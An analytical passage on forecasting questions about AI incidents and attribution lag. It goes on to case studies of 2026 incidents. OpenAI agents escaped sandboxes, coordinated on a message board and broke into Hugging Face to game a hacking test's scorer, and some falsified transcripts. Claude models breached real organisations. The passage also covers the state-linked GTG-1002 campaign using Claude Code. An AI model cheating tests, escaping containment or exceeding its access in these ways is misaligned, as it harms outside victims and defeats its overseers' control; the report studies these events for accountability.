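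Manifold's *Who blew up the Nord Stream 2 pipeline?* takes the opposite approach, staying open until there is "a clear actor beyond a reasonable doubt", and more than one answer can be right. Traders have argued more about the wording than the evidence. The creator defined "involved" as knowing about the sabotage and contributing to it beforehand. One trader asked how much Polish help would make Poland involved. Another thought that either knowledge or a contribution might be enough, which could make the United States involved because it reportedly heard of a Ukrainian plan three months before the explosions. A third had avoided betting on Ukraine because it was unclear whether President Zelensky had approved the attack or private citizens had acted alone.

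The prices in early 2026 were also inconsistent. Ukraine stood at 77% and Poland at 62%, while a separate answer, "Poland and Ukraine", stood at 3%. Taken literally, the first two prices imply at least a 39% chance of both, because they add up to 139%. Some traders considered the combined answer redundant, so they may have been betting on how the creator would treat it.

Four years after the Nord Stream explosions, there is still no verdict. Fakti.bg's *Under increased security measures in Hamburg! Trial of Nord Stream explosions begins* (2026) reports that a former Ukrainian officer, Serhiy Kuznetsov, has gone on trial in Germany, with hearings planned into 2027. He denies involvement. Italian police arrested him in August 2025, so a question that required a conviction within three years of the explosions would have resolved No a month later.

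Even a conviction may not settle the whole Manifold market. According to DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*, prosecutors say in the indictment that the saboteurs acted on the orders of Ukrainian state agencies, which Zelensky denies. The court could convict Kuznetsov for his part in carrying out the sabotage and still leave doubt about who sponsored it.

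### The origin of COVID-19

Platforms have tried several ways to ask whether the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, and all of them have had problems. On Metaculus, 877 forecasters answered *Will it turn out that Covid-19 originated inside a research lab* and put the chance at 6%. The question resolved Ambiguous, so none of them received a score.

Asking about an official conclusion didn't help either. Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) had a deadline of 1 June 2022 and a community forecast of 37%, but it resolved Ambiguous in December 2021, almost six months early. The word "conclude" is hard to apply to intelligence agencies because they can make judgments with low confidence. An agency that thinks a laboratory accident is somewhat more likely than not has arguably concluded something, but a reasonable resolver could disagree.

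Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* is the clearest example of a market kept open until there is an answer. Its creator will resolve it only once he is at least 98% confident of the answer and thinks that more relevant evidence is unlikely to appear soon. He expects this to take many years and has promised to keep the market open indefinitely if necessary. It nominally closes in 2040, and in 2026 its price was 25%.

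Metaculus then asked about that market's price, which has a definite value every day even if nobody ever learns where the virus came from. *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" be higher* (2025) asked whether the price would spend most of the last week of 2025 above 68% or below 28%. Metaculus annulled this question too, after 847 people had made forecasts.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021) was one of two paired questions. Forecasters gave their own opinion on it, but the organisers scored only the other question, which was to predict the crowd's average opinion on 1 October 2021. Everyone could therefore get a score within four months, but only for predicting one another's opinions. The organisers admitted that people could improve their scores by giving dishonest opinions on the unscored question,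 and asked them not to.

### How much does a deadline lower the chance of a Yes?

Suppose a question resolves Yes only if an event happens within a window of T months and somebody attributes it by the end of the g-month grace period that follows. Let p be the chance that the event happens in the window, and let G(x) be the chance that investigators attribute it within x months.

If the event happens t months into the window, investigators have T + g − t months left. Their chance of finishing in time is G(T + g − t). If the event is equally likely to happen at any point in the window, the share of events attributed in time is the average of those chances:

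f = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ G(T + g − t) dt

The chance of a Yes is then p × f.

A simplified version of G gives equal probability to one lag from each of the three cases: 4.6 months for Krebs's article on Mirai's authors, 23.5 months for the detailed account of Stuxnet, and 127 months for Bowden's article on Conficker. In this example, p is 20% and the window is 36 months, with no grace period.

If attribution takes as long as it did for Mirai, an event counts only if it happens in the first 31.4 months of the window, or 87% of it. With the Stuxnet lag, it must happen in the first 12.5 months, or 35%. With the Conficker lag, it can never count, so the share is 0%. The average of the three shares is about 41%, so f ≈ 0.41 and the chance of a Yes is about 8.1%. Someone who considered only whether the event would happen would forecast 20%, about two and a half times as high.

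A grace period of 24 months raises f to two-thirds and the chance of a Yes to 13.3%, because every event with a Mirai or Stuxnet lag counts. Lengthening the grace period further would not change f until it passed 91 months, when the earliest events with the Conficker lag would begin to count. Shortening the window to 12 months, with no grace period, lowers f to about 0.21. If p were still 20%, the chance of a Yes would be 4.1%, but p would normally be lower as well.

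The next table applies the three rules to 100 questions of this kind, each with a 36-month window. On average, the event happens in 20 of them. The table assumes that by the deadline everyone can see whether an incident has happened, and only its cause is in doubt.

| Rule | Yes | No | No answer | Yes as a share of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No by default | 8.1 | 91.9 | 0 | 8.1% |
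| No by default, after a 24-month grace period | 13.3 | 86.7 | 0 | 13.3% |
| Annul unattributed events at the deadline | 8.1 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 9.2% |
| Wait, as things stand 24 months after the deadline | 13.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 14.3% |
| Wait until every attribution is in | 20.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 20.0% |

Annulment barely improves on No by default, because it removes 11.9 questions and the event happened in every one of them. In practice it would also remove some questions in which a similar incident had a different cause. If there were 20 such questions, with the same lags, the share of Yes would be 10.7%, still about half of p.

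A No resolution is also weak evidence that the event did not happen. The event did happen in 11.9 of the 91.9 questions that resolve No by default, so someone who knows only that a question resolved No should still put the chance of the event at 12.9%, compared with the original 20%. With the 24-month grace period, that chance falls to 7.7%.

### Why three cases can't supply a real G

The toy numbers illustrate the formula, but nobody should use them for an actual forecast. Mirai, Stuxnet and Conficker are famous and very different cases, not a random sample. Their lags also end at different levels of attribution. Stuxnet's 23.5 months runs to the detailed account of the operation, while the other two lags run to a first public identification. Using Stuxnet's first public identification, at 7.0 months, would raise the chance of a Yes from 8.1% to 11.2%.

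The lags start at public discovery, but the formula starts at the event. This makes little difference for Mirai. For Stuxnet, the detailed account came more than 40 months after the first attacks in 2008, too late for any three-year window.

All three cases also have an answer of some kind, but others, such as Slammer, remain unsolved, so a realistic G would level off below 100%.

The eleven worms and wipers compared earlier give a slightly better estimate of f because they include four unsolved cases. If a first public identification is enough to settle the question, f is 0.51 for a 36-month window and the chance of a Yes is 10.3%. If a legal finding is required, f is only 0.16 and the chance is 3.2%. Adding a 24-month grace period raises these chances to 10.9% and 5.5%, so the standard of proof matters far more than the grace period for cases like these. But the list is short, and none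 of the eleven programs involved an AI agent.

The formula also assumes that events are spread evenly over the window. If AI incidents become more common, more of them will happen shortly before the deadline, leaving little time to investigate. Suppose the chance of the event rises steadily from zero over the 36 months, while p stays at 20%. With the three toy lags, f falls to 0.29 and the chance of a Yes to 5.9%.

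### What this does to forecasters' records

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Suppose Ana predicts AI incidents very well but doesn't consider attribution. She forecasts 20% on all 100 questions in the table. If unanswered questions resolve No by default, only about eight resolve Yes, so she seems to exaggerate the danger.

Ben forecasts 8.1% and looks perfectly calibrated. His expected Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.075, which is better than Ana's 0.089 because lower scores are better. He deserves the better score, because the question was whether someone would prove the cause in time. But his record doesn't show how likely he thinks an AI incident is, which matters a lot to a reader who wants to know how dangerous AI systems are. He could have reached 8.1% from a 20% chance of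 the event and an f of 0.41, or from a 12% chance and an f of two-thirds.

Under annulment, Ana would still look too pessimistic, since only 9.2% of her scored questions would resolve Yes. Questions that end without an answer don't count, so a forecaster who wanted the best score would give 9.2%. Annulment also wastes effort, as it did for the 877 people who forecast the laboratory origin of COVID-19 on Metaculus and learned nothing about their own judgment from the question.

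Waiting for the answer gives the right record in the end, but until then Yes answers can be overrepresented among the resolved questions. The table assumes that a question can resolve No at the deadline if there has been no incident. But when an incident has happened and only its cause is in doubt, a No may need proof of its own. For example, if the question is whether an AI system acted without human direction, a leaked log might prove a Yes within weeks, while doubts about a No might last for years.

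### What this does to market prices

A long wait also makes prices harder to interpret, because traders can't use the money they've put into a market for anything else while it is open. Suppose Carla thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and she could earn 5% a year on her money elsewhere. The market will resolve in ten years, and the platform pays no interest. A dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents to her today, so she would pay at most 12 cents for a Yes token (20% of 61) and 49 cents for a No token (80% of 61).

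A Yes share and a No share together pay one dollar, so if No costs 49 cents, Yes costs 51. At any Yes price between 12 and 51 cents, Carla has no reason to trade. The price could stay at 40 cents even if every trader agreed with her that the chance was 20%. If the market resolved after one year, the range would be only 19 to 24 cents.

Zvi, in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, deals with part of this problem by resolving some of his markets early. He does so if the price is above 95% or below 5% (90% or 10% for markets that run for several years) and he agrees with the market but thinks the remaining gap mostly reflects interest rates. This works when the answer is nearly certain, but it wouldn't help with a market like the one on the origin of COVID-19, which still stood at 25%.

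Manifold has also lent traders their mana back after a few months, and the creator of its COVID-19 market argues that waiting therefore doesn't hurt them. Loans solve most of the problem of tied-up mana, but traders still have to guess what one person will believe many years from now and whether he will ever be confident enough to resolve the market.

A 50-50 settlement distorts prices differently. Suppose Polymarket's voters chose it for every unattributed event in the example and each token paid 50 cents. A Yes token would be worth about 14 cents, made up of 8.1 for the chance of a real Yes and half of 11.9 for the chance of an event that nobody could attribute in time. That is closer to the 20% chance of the event than 8.1 is, but only by coincidence. Even if p were 2%, a Yes token would pay 50 cents on an incident that had already happened and whose cause was sure to stay unknown.

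### Are strict deadlines better anyway?

There is a good case for strict deadlines. Forecasters get their scores while they can still learn from them, and traders get their money back on a date they knew in advance. Nobody has to find the question's author years later or decide whether a new document is conclusive. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. A question about who wrote Conficker could have stayed open for more than ten years, and the resolver would still have had little more than Bowden's article to go on.

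The chance that someone will prove the cause in time can also be useful in itself. An insurer that pays claims only on public proof, or a government that will act only after an official finding, needs to know p × f, which is the 8.1% rather than the 20%.

But most people who read a forecast about AI incidents want to know how likely the incidents are. They can't work that out from an 8.1% forecast without knowing f, and nobody has good enough data to estimate it. In the toy cases with evenly spread events, f ranged from 0.21 to 0.67 depending on the window and the grace period. If f could be anywhere in that range, an 8.1% forecast could mean that the event had anywhere from a 12% to a 39% chance of happening.

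Allowing more time for proof needn't delay most of the answers. Of the 100 questions above, 80 have no incident and can resolve No at the deadline, and another eight can resolve Yes by then. Only the remaining twelve need a grace period, which the platform could set at two years.

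## How quickly did the facts come out when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public learned of the attack five days before learning that the agents belonged to OpenAI. A detailed, independent account of what the agents were seeking came out five weeks after that, and it differed from the earlier accounts on an important point. Models made by Anthropic, another AI developer, had been breaking into other organisations' systems since April, but Anthropic discovered this only in late July, when it searched its records.

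In both cases the developer was testing its models' hacking skills. It had made the models and was also running them, so it was both author and operator in the terms used for malware, though nobody at either company had told the agents to attack these victims. The dates below come from the companies' own reports and, in the last row, from outside researchers:

| Step | Hugging Face | Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models |
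|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | From April |
| Victim noticed | By 13 July | Two had not noticed before Anthropic told them; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |
| Developer found out | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 27 July |
| Public learned of the break-in | 16 July | 30 July |
| Public learned whose models did it | 21 July | 30 July |
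| Developer's first account of motive | 21 July | 30 July |
| Independent account of motive | 26 August | Review by METR planned |

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to exploit a known software flaw. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code.

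Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security warnings, flagged it, and staff shut the agents out on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company made this claim about autonomy before it knew who was operating the agents.

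Hugging Face already had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Staff had AI models analyse the record, which took hours instead of the usual days, but they still couldn't tell which model had carried out the attack. They thought it might be a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a freely downloadable one without any. They didn't mention the possibility that an AI company had lost control of its own test. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that Hugging Face still hadn't publicly attributed the attack.

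OpenAI didn't suspect itself either. According to its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own research systems. At first the staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. This reply was how OpenAI realised it was responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which drew on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

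Hugging Face also told OpenAI that, while investigating, it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents stored their files. So Hugging Face had a clue to the culprit before OpenAI got in touch. Accusing OpenAI on that evidence alone would have been rash, since an attacker could have hijacked the server. But once the two companies compared their evidence, they made the connection in less than a day.

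On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. This was the first public identification. OpenAI named one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers, and described the other only as a more capable "pre-release model". Under EuRepoC's scheme, the announcement is a self-attribution, but it deserves more trust than most such claims because it was embarrassing for the company and fitted evidence that the victim had collected separately.

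A legal finding, if there ever is one, will take much longer. In early August, Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under the American computer crime law. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. If a Hugging Face case moved at the same pace as Morris's, a conviction would come in about October 2027.

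### What OpenAI's first account left out

In its first announcement OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the August report describes several earlier signs that something was wrong:

- **Around 26 May** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
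- **On 27 June** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **On 5 July**, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

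OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling such incidents hadn't understood how significant the messages between agents were. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

The August report also describes earlier activity on Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May other agents used exposed credentials to write to the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July attack. The earlier activity seems to have been much less serious, but OpenAI published its account more than three months after the first of these events.

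The term "pre-release model" needed correcting because it suggested a product that customers would soon be able to buy. On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. If a forecasting question had asked whether a model awaiting release would cause such an incident, a resolver could reasonably have resolved it as yes on 21 July and learned a week later that this was wrong.

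### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI first said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to get the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face reached much the same conclusion in a technical timeline published in late July. It described the intrusion, in the summary that Schneier quotes, as an attempt to cheat by stealing the answers. The agents had opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or with CyberGym, a similar test. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

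The first outside researchers to examine OpenAI's records came to a different view. Two worked at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked, while stealing the answers seems to have been less important.

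Their explanation starts with a fault in the test. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many of the agents on the board were therefore working on tasks that were probably impossible.

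Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task without solving it. But they took a paper they had read about ExploitGym to mean that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they thought a stolen or unexplained answer would be useless. They hoped that records of other attempts at the test, stored on Hugging Face, would show them how to get past this check.

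The agents broke into another company to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. That version looked only at the answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

OpenAI published its own report the same day and still wrote that the agents had tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Both accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. The five datasets don't settle whether the agents were looking for answers or for clues about the scorer, because they might well have opened the same files in either case. But the researchers' account is more convincing, because it explains why agents that already had the answers would go to so much trouble.

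The agents may also have had several motives. Many joined only after others had found a way in, which the researchers attribute partly to a general inclination to help other agents. One agent that had organised much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face might be hosting the programs used in the test, so that it could swap them for easier ones, but it was wrong about that too. It is also unclear whether an agent's written reasoning can prove a motive at all.

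The exact wording of a forecasting question would have mattered a great deal. "Did the agents attack Hugging Face to cheat on a test?" could have resolved yes on 21 July, and that answer would still look right. "Did they attack it to steal the answers?" could also have resolved yes that day, with the developer and the victim in agreement, but that answer would have looked doubtful five weeks later.

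### How much METR and Redwood were able to see

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The public therefore can't learn from the independent report whether OpenAI handled the June and July alerts reasonably, and has only OpenAI's own account of this.

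On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning. After the researchers pointed out the gaps in this selection, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

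To check whether important agents were missing from their collection, the researchers took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI had steered the researchers away from a large group of agents that behaved differently, at least on that board and in those six days.

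Other limits were harder to get around:

- The researchers couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but warned that they might not have noticed if it had.
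- Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but better ones might have escaped them.

OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public. The researchers' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the published version. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work.

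The researchers also acknowledge in a footnote that AI companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents if their report was too harsh, and that they had this in mind when making judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The finding about motive is probably the least affected, since it rests on extensive raw material and contradicts what their host had been telling the public.

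### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and staff found signs of trouble the same day and stopped all cyber tests. By the next day they had found six runs in which Anthropic's model, Claude, had broken into real systems of three organisations.

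Claude's task in each was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. According to its instructions, everything was a simulation and it had no internet access. But it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. So unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of its test environment.

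Three different versions of Claude were involved, and Anthropic gives a separate account of each:

- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway, and in none did it stop for that reason.
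- **Mythos 5** published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. Its reasoning included the thought that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation. One of its arguments was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the scene.
- **An internal test model** broke into one company's application, worked out later that the target was real, and stopped.

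These accounts came out within a week of the discovery, but Anthropic holds nearly all of the evidence. The company withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims, though it promised to release one with light redactions. It argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for a model that had been told, wrongly, that nothing around it was real, but it is harder to accept for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued.

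Anthropic was also discussing an outside review in which METR could read all the transcripts and run the models involved. At OpenAI, METR's researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

The attribution lag here is zero by the usual measure, because the public learned of the break-ins and of Anthropic's responsibility in the same post. That measure leaves out about three months in which nobody seems to have known about the break-ins. An investigator who started from the victims would have made no progress, since the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusion.

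### Slow to find out or slow to tell?

A developer can be late because it doesn't know what its agents have done, or because it knows and hasn't told anyone. The Australian government's Medicare portal is a case in which both kinds of delay may have been long. An OpenAI agent accessed the portal on 18 June 2026, OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government was in the dark until 10 September. In the table, a range means that only the month is known for one of the dates:

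| Case | Days from break-in until the developer found out | Days from then until it told the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 |
| The earliest of Anthropic's breaches | 85–114 | 3 |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 | 10–40 |

In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, almost all of the delay came from finding out what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection to the attack, and told the public a day later. It had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had the name of an OpenAI server in its files. Anthropic could have kept quiet for much longer without anyone noticing, but told the public six days after it found the breaches.

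In the Medicare case, the government was told 84 days after the access. At least 10 of those days, and possibly 40, passed after the company had discovered the access. This matters to forecasters because better monitoring can shorten the time to discovery but not the time from discovery to disclosure, which depends on the company's willingness to speak and on any law that requires it to.

The first delay was short for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI was monitoring its own cyber tests from 25 to 28 July when agents behaved in ways it hadn't authorised, and it reported the incident within about ten days. It didn't have to search months of old records, and it wasn't reporting on its own product.

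Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the warning. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the staff on call correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym but let the test run.

### Do developers' logs make attribution faster?

AI developers can record what their agents do and the reasoning the agents write down. Nobody could keep such records on the people who wrote Conficker, so it's natural to expect AI incidents to be easier to attribute than malware.

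The 2026 cases partly support this. OpenAI went from an unexplained alert to the right answer in about a day, and Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in two days, while Krebs, working from the outside, needed months to identify Mirai's main author. But OpenAI's five-day lag was longer than those in the fastest malware cases, the Morris worm (three days) and NotPetya (four days).

Logs seem to have made a bigger difference in establishing motive. A reliable account of motive took 15.4 months for Mirai's makers and 23.5 months for Stuxnet, and there is still none for Conficker. For the Hugging Face break-in, a rough but correct account took five days and a detailed one took 41 days, both counted from the victim's disclosure.

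These cases include only the break-ins that somebody found and made public. On 22 July, a list of such break-ins drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures would have had one clear example, in which the culprit was named ten days after the attack began. By 30 July the list would have had four, and the oldest of the three new ones had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found those three only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, so the list would be missing any break-ins by the agents of companies that didn't look.

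Other cases seem to be missing too. OpenAI said on 28 July that its models had got into "a few accounts" on outside services during other tests, but gave no dates. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, though these may not have been break-ins. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

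We also can't conclude much from the fact that every case in the tables has a known culprit. Anthropic's breaches became public because Anthropic admitted to them, so they could never have appeared as unsolved. Of the four break-ins in the first table, only Hugging Face's became public before anyone knew who was behind it. It is the only one whose attribution lag can be measured in the same way as Stuxnet's or Mirai's, and one case isn't enough to show that break-ins by AI agents are attributed quickly.

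It was also an unusually easy case, because the operator was a large company that had kept its records and was willing to admit what it found. If a criminal had used a commercial model for the same attack, the developer's logs might have led to an account under a false name. If the criminal had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, no developer would have had any logs of the attack. Investigators would then have been left with roughly what Hugging Face had on 16 July, a record of 17,000 actions and nobody to connect them to.

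## Can investigators show that an AI system acted on its own, and why?

Investigators can often show that an AI system carried out most of an attack, and sometimes that it picked the target. They can rarely show that nobody was directing it, because any orders may be in records they don't have. Motive is even harder to show. The best evidence is usually the reasoning the system wrote down as it worked, and it isn't clear how far to trust that.

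### Autonomy is a matter of degree

An attack can be autonomous in some respects and not in others, so it helps to ask who chose the goal, the target and the steps, and who could have stopped it. When Milo told his agent to get into the waterworks' billing system, he chose the goal and the victim, while the agent chose the pump controllers and the commands that got it there. Milo could have stopped the agent if he was watching. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff set the goal of passing a hacking test, but the agents chose the victim.

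Published scales compress these questions into a single number. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same levels and traces the idea back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled work under the sea. Applied to the waterworks, the five levels look like this:

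| Level | User's role | What Milo does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the attack himself and asks the agent for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions while it does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Approves risky steps, such as entering the pump controllers, and supplies missing passwords |
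| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and has only an off-switch |

At level 5 the agent clearly acted without human direction once it had started. Level 4 is harder to judge. If the agent picked the pumps and Milo clicked "approve" without reading the request, a resolver could reasonably decide either way. Feng and colleagues similarly say that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

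The scale describes how someone designed an agent, but an investigator has to find out what happened in one attack. The scale also leaves out who chose the target, so Milo's agent could be at level 5 whether he named the waterworks or told it to find any utility with weak security.

People also disagree about what full autonomy would require. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a September survey of autonomy scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, unless full autonomy means more than choosing a victim and breaking in without being told to.

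### How much of the GTG-1002 campaign did the AI carry out?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to spy on roughly 30 companies and government agencies. They got into a handful of them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that it was working for the Chinese state. The company went public on 13 November, about two months after detection. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) credited Claude with 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a shorter summary called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

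The hackers chose the targets and built a program that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Claude searched the victims' networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. A person had to approve the move from looking around to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimated in its summary that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. This is roughly level 4 on the five-level scale.

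Anthropic says it worked out Claude's share of the work from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it didn't publish the calculation. The result also depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude accounted for between 86% and 99% of the time spent, but the person made the decision to go ahead.

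The speed is good evidence that nobody checked every step. At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it a day later. But speed doesn't show who made the decisions, since an ordinary scanning program also works faster than a person. According to Anthropic's report, the framework kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Some of what looks like Claude's independence was therefore conventional automation that people had written.

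Several security experts were unimpressed. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let others recognise the attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still didn't know how often people had needed to intervene. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that these attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else could.

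Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the traces privately with technology firms and research laboratories. He acknowledged that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system. He also said that Claude listed what it found on a target's network and then waited for a person to review the list. Klein thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without the system, but said that "you still need a human operator".

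According to the usage logs, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. CyberScoop reports this as circumstantial evidence of a link to China. These hours also suggest that people were present while Claude worked, because an agent that needed nobody could have continued overnight.

The critics didn't show that the 80 to 90% figure was wrong, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it. Klein's description is believable partly because it undercuts his own company's headline. A resolver deciding whether an attack had happened "without substantial human intervention" could have cited Anthropic's summary to support a Yes or Klein's interview to support a No.

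### PromptLock and the danger of early reports

On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. In place of much of the usual attack code, PromptLock contained prompts that it sent to a language model. The model wrote the code while the program ran and decided whether to copy the victim's files or encrypt them.

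ESET said from the start that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept. Some coverage was less careful, such as Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*, which ran under the line "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

Researchers at New York University, not criminal hackers, had built the program as a prototype for a paper called *Ransomware 3.0*. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files, and Infosecurity Magazine later added to its report that the researchers had uploaded them there themselves.

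The date of the correction depends on the source. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned where the ransomware came from two days after announcing it. The OECD's incident database entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), named the university on 2 September. ESET updated its article on 3 September, a week after its press release.

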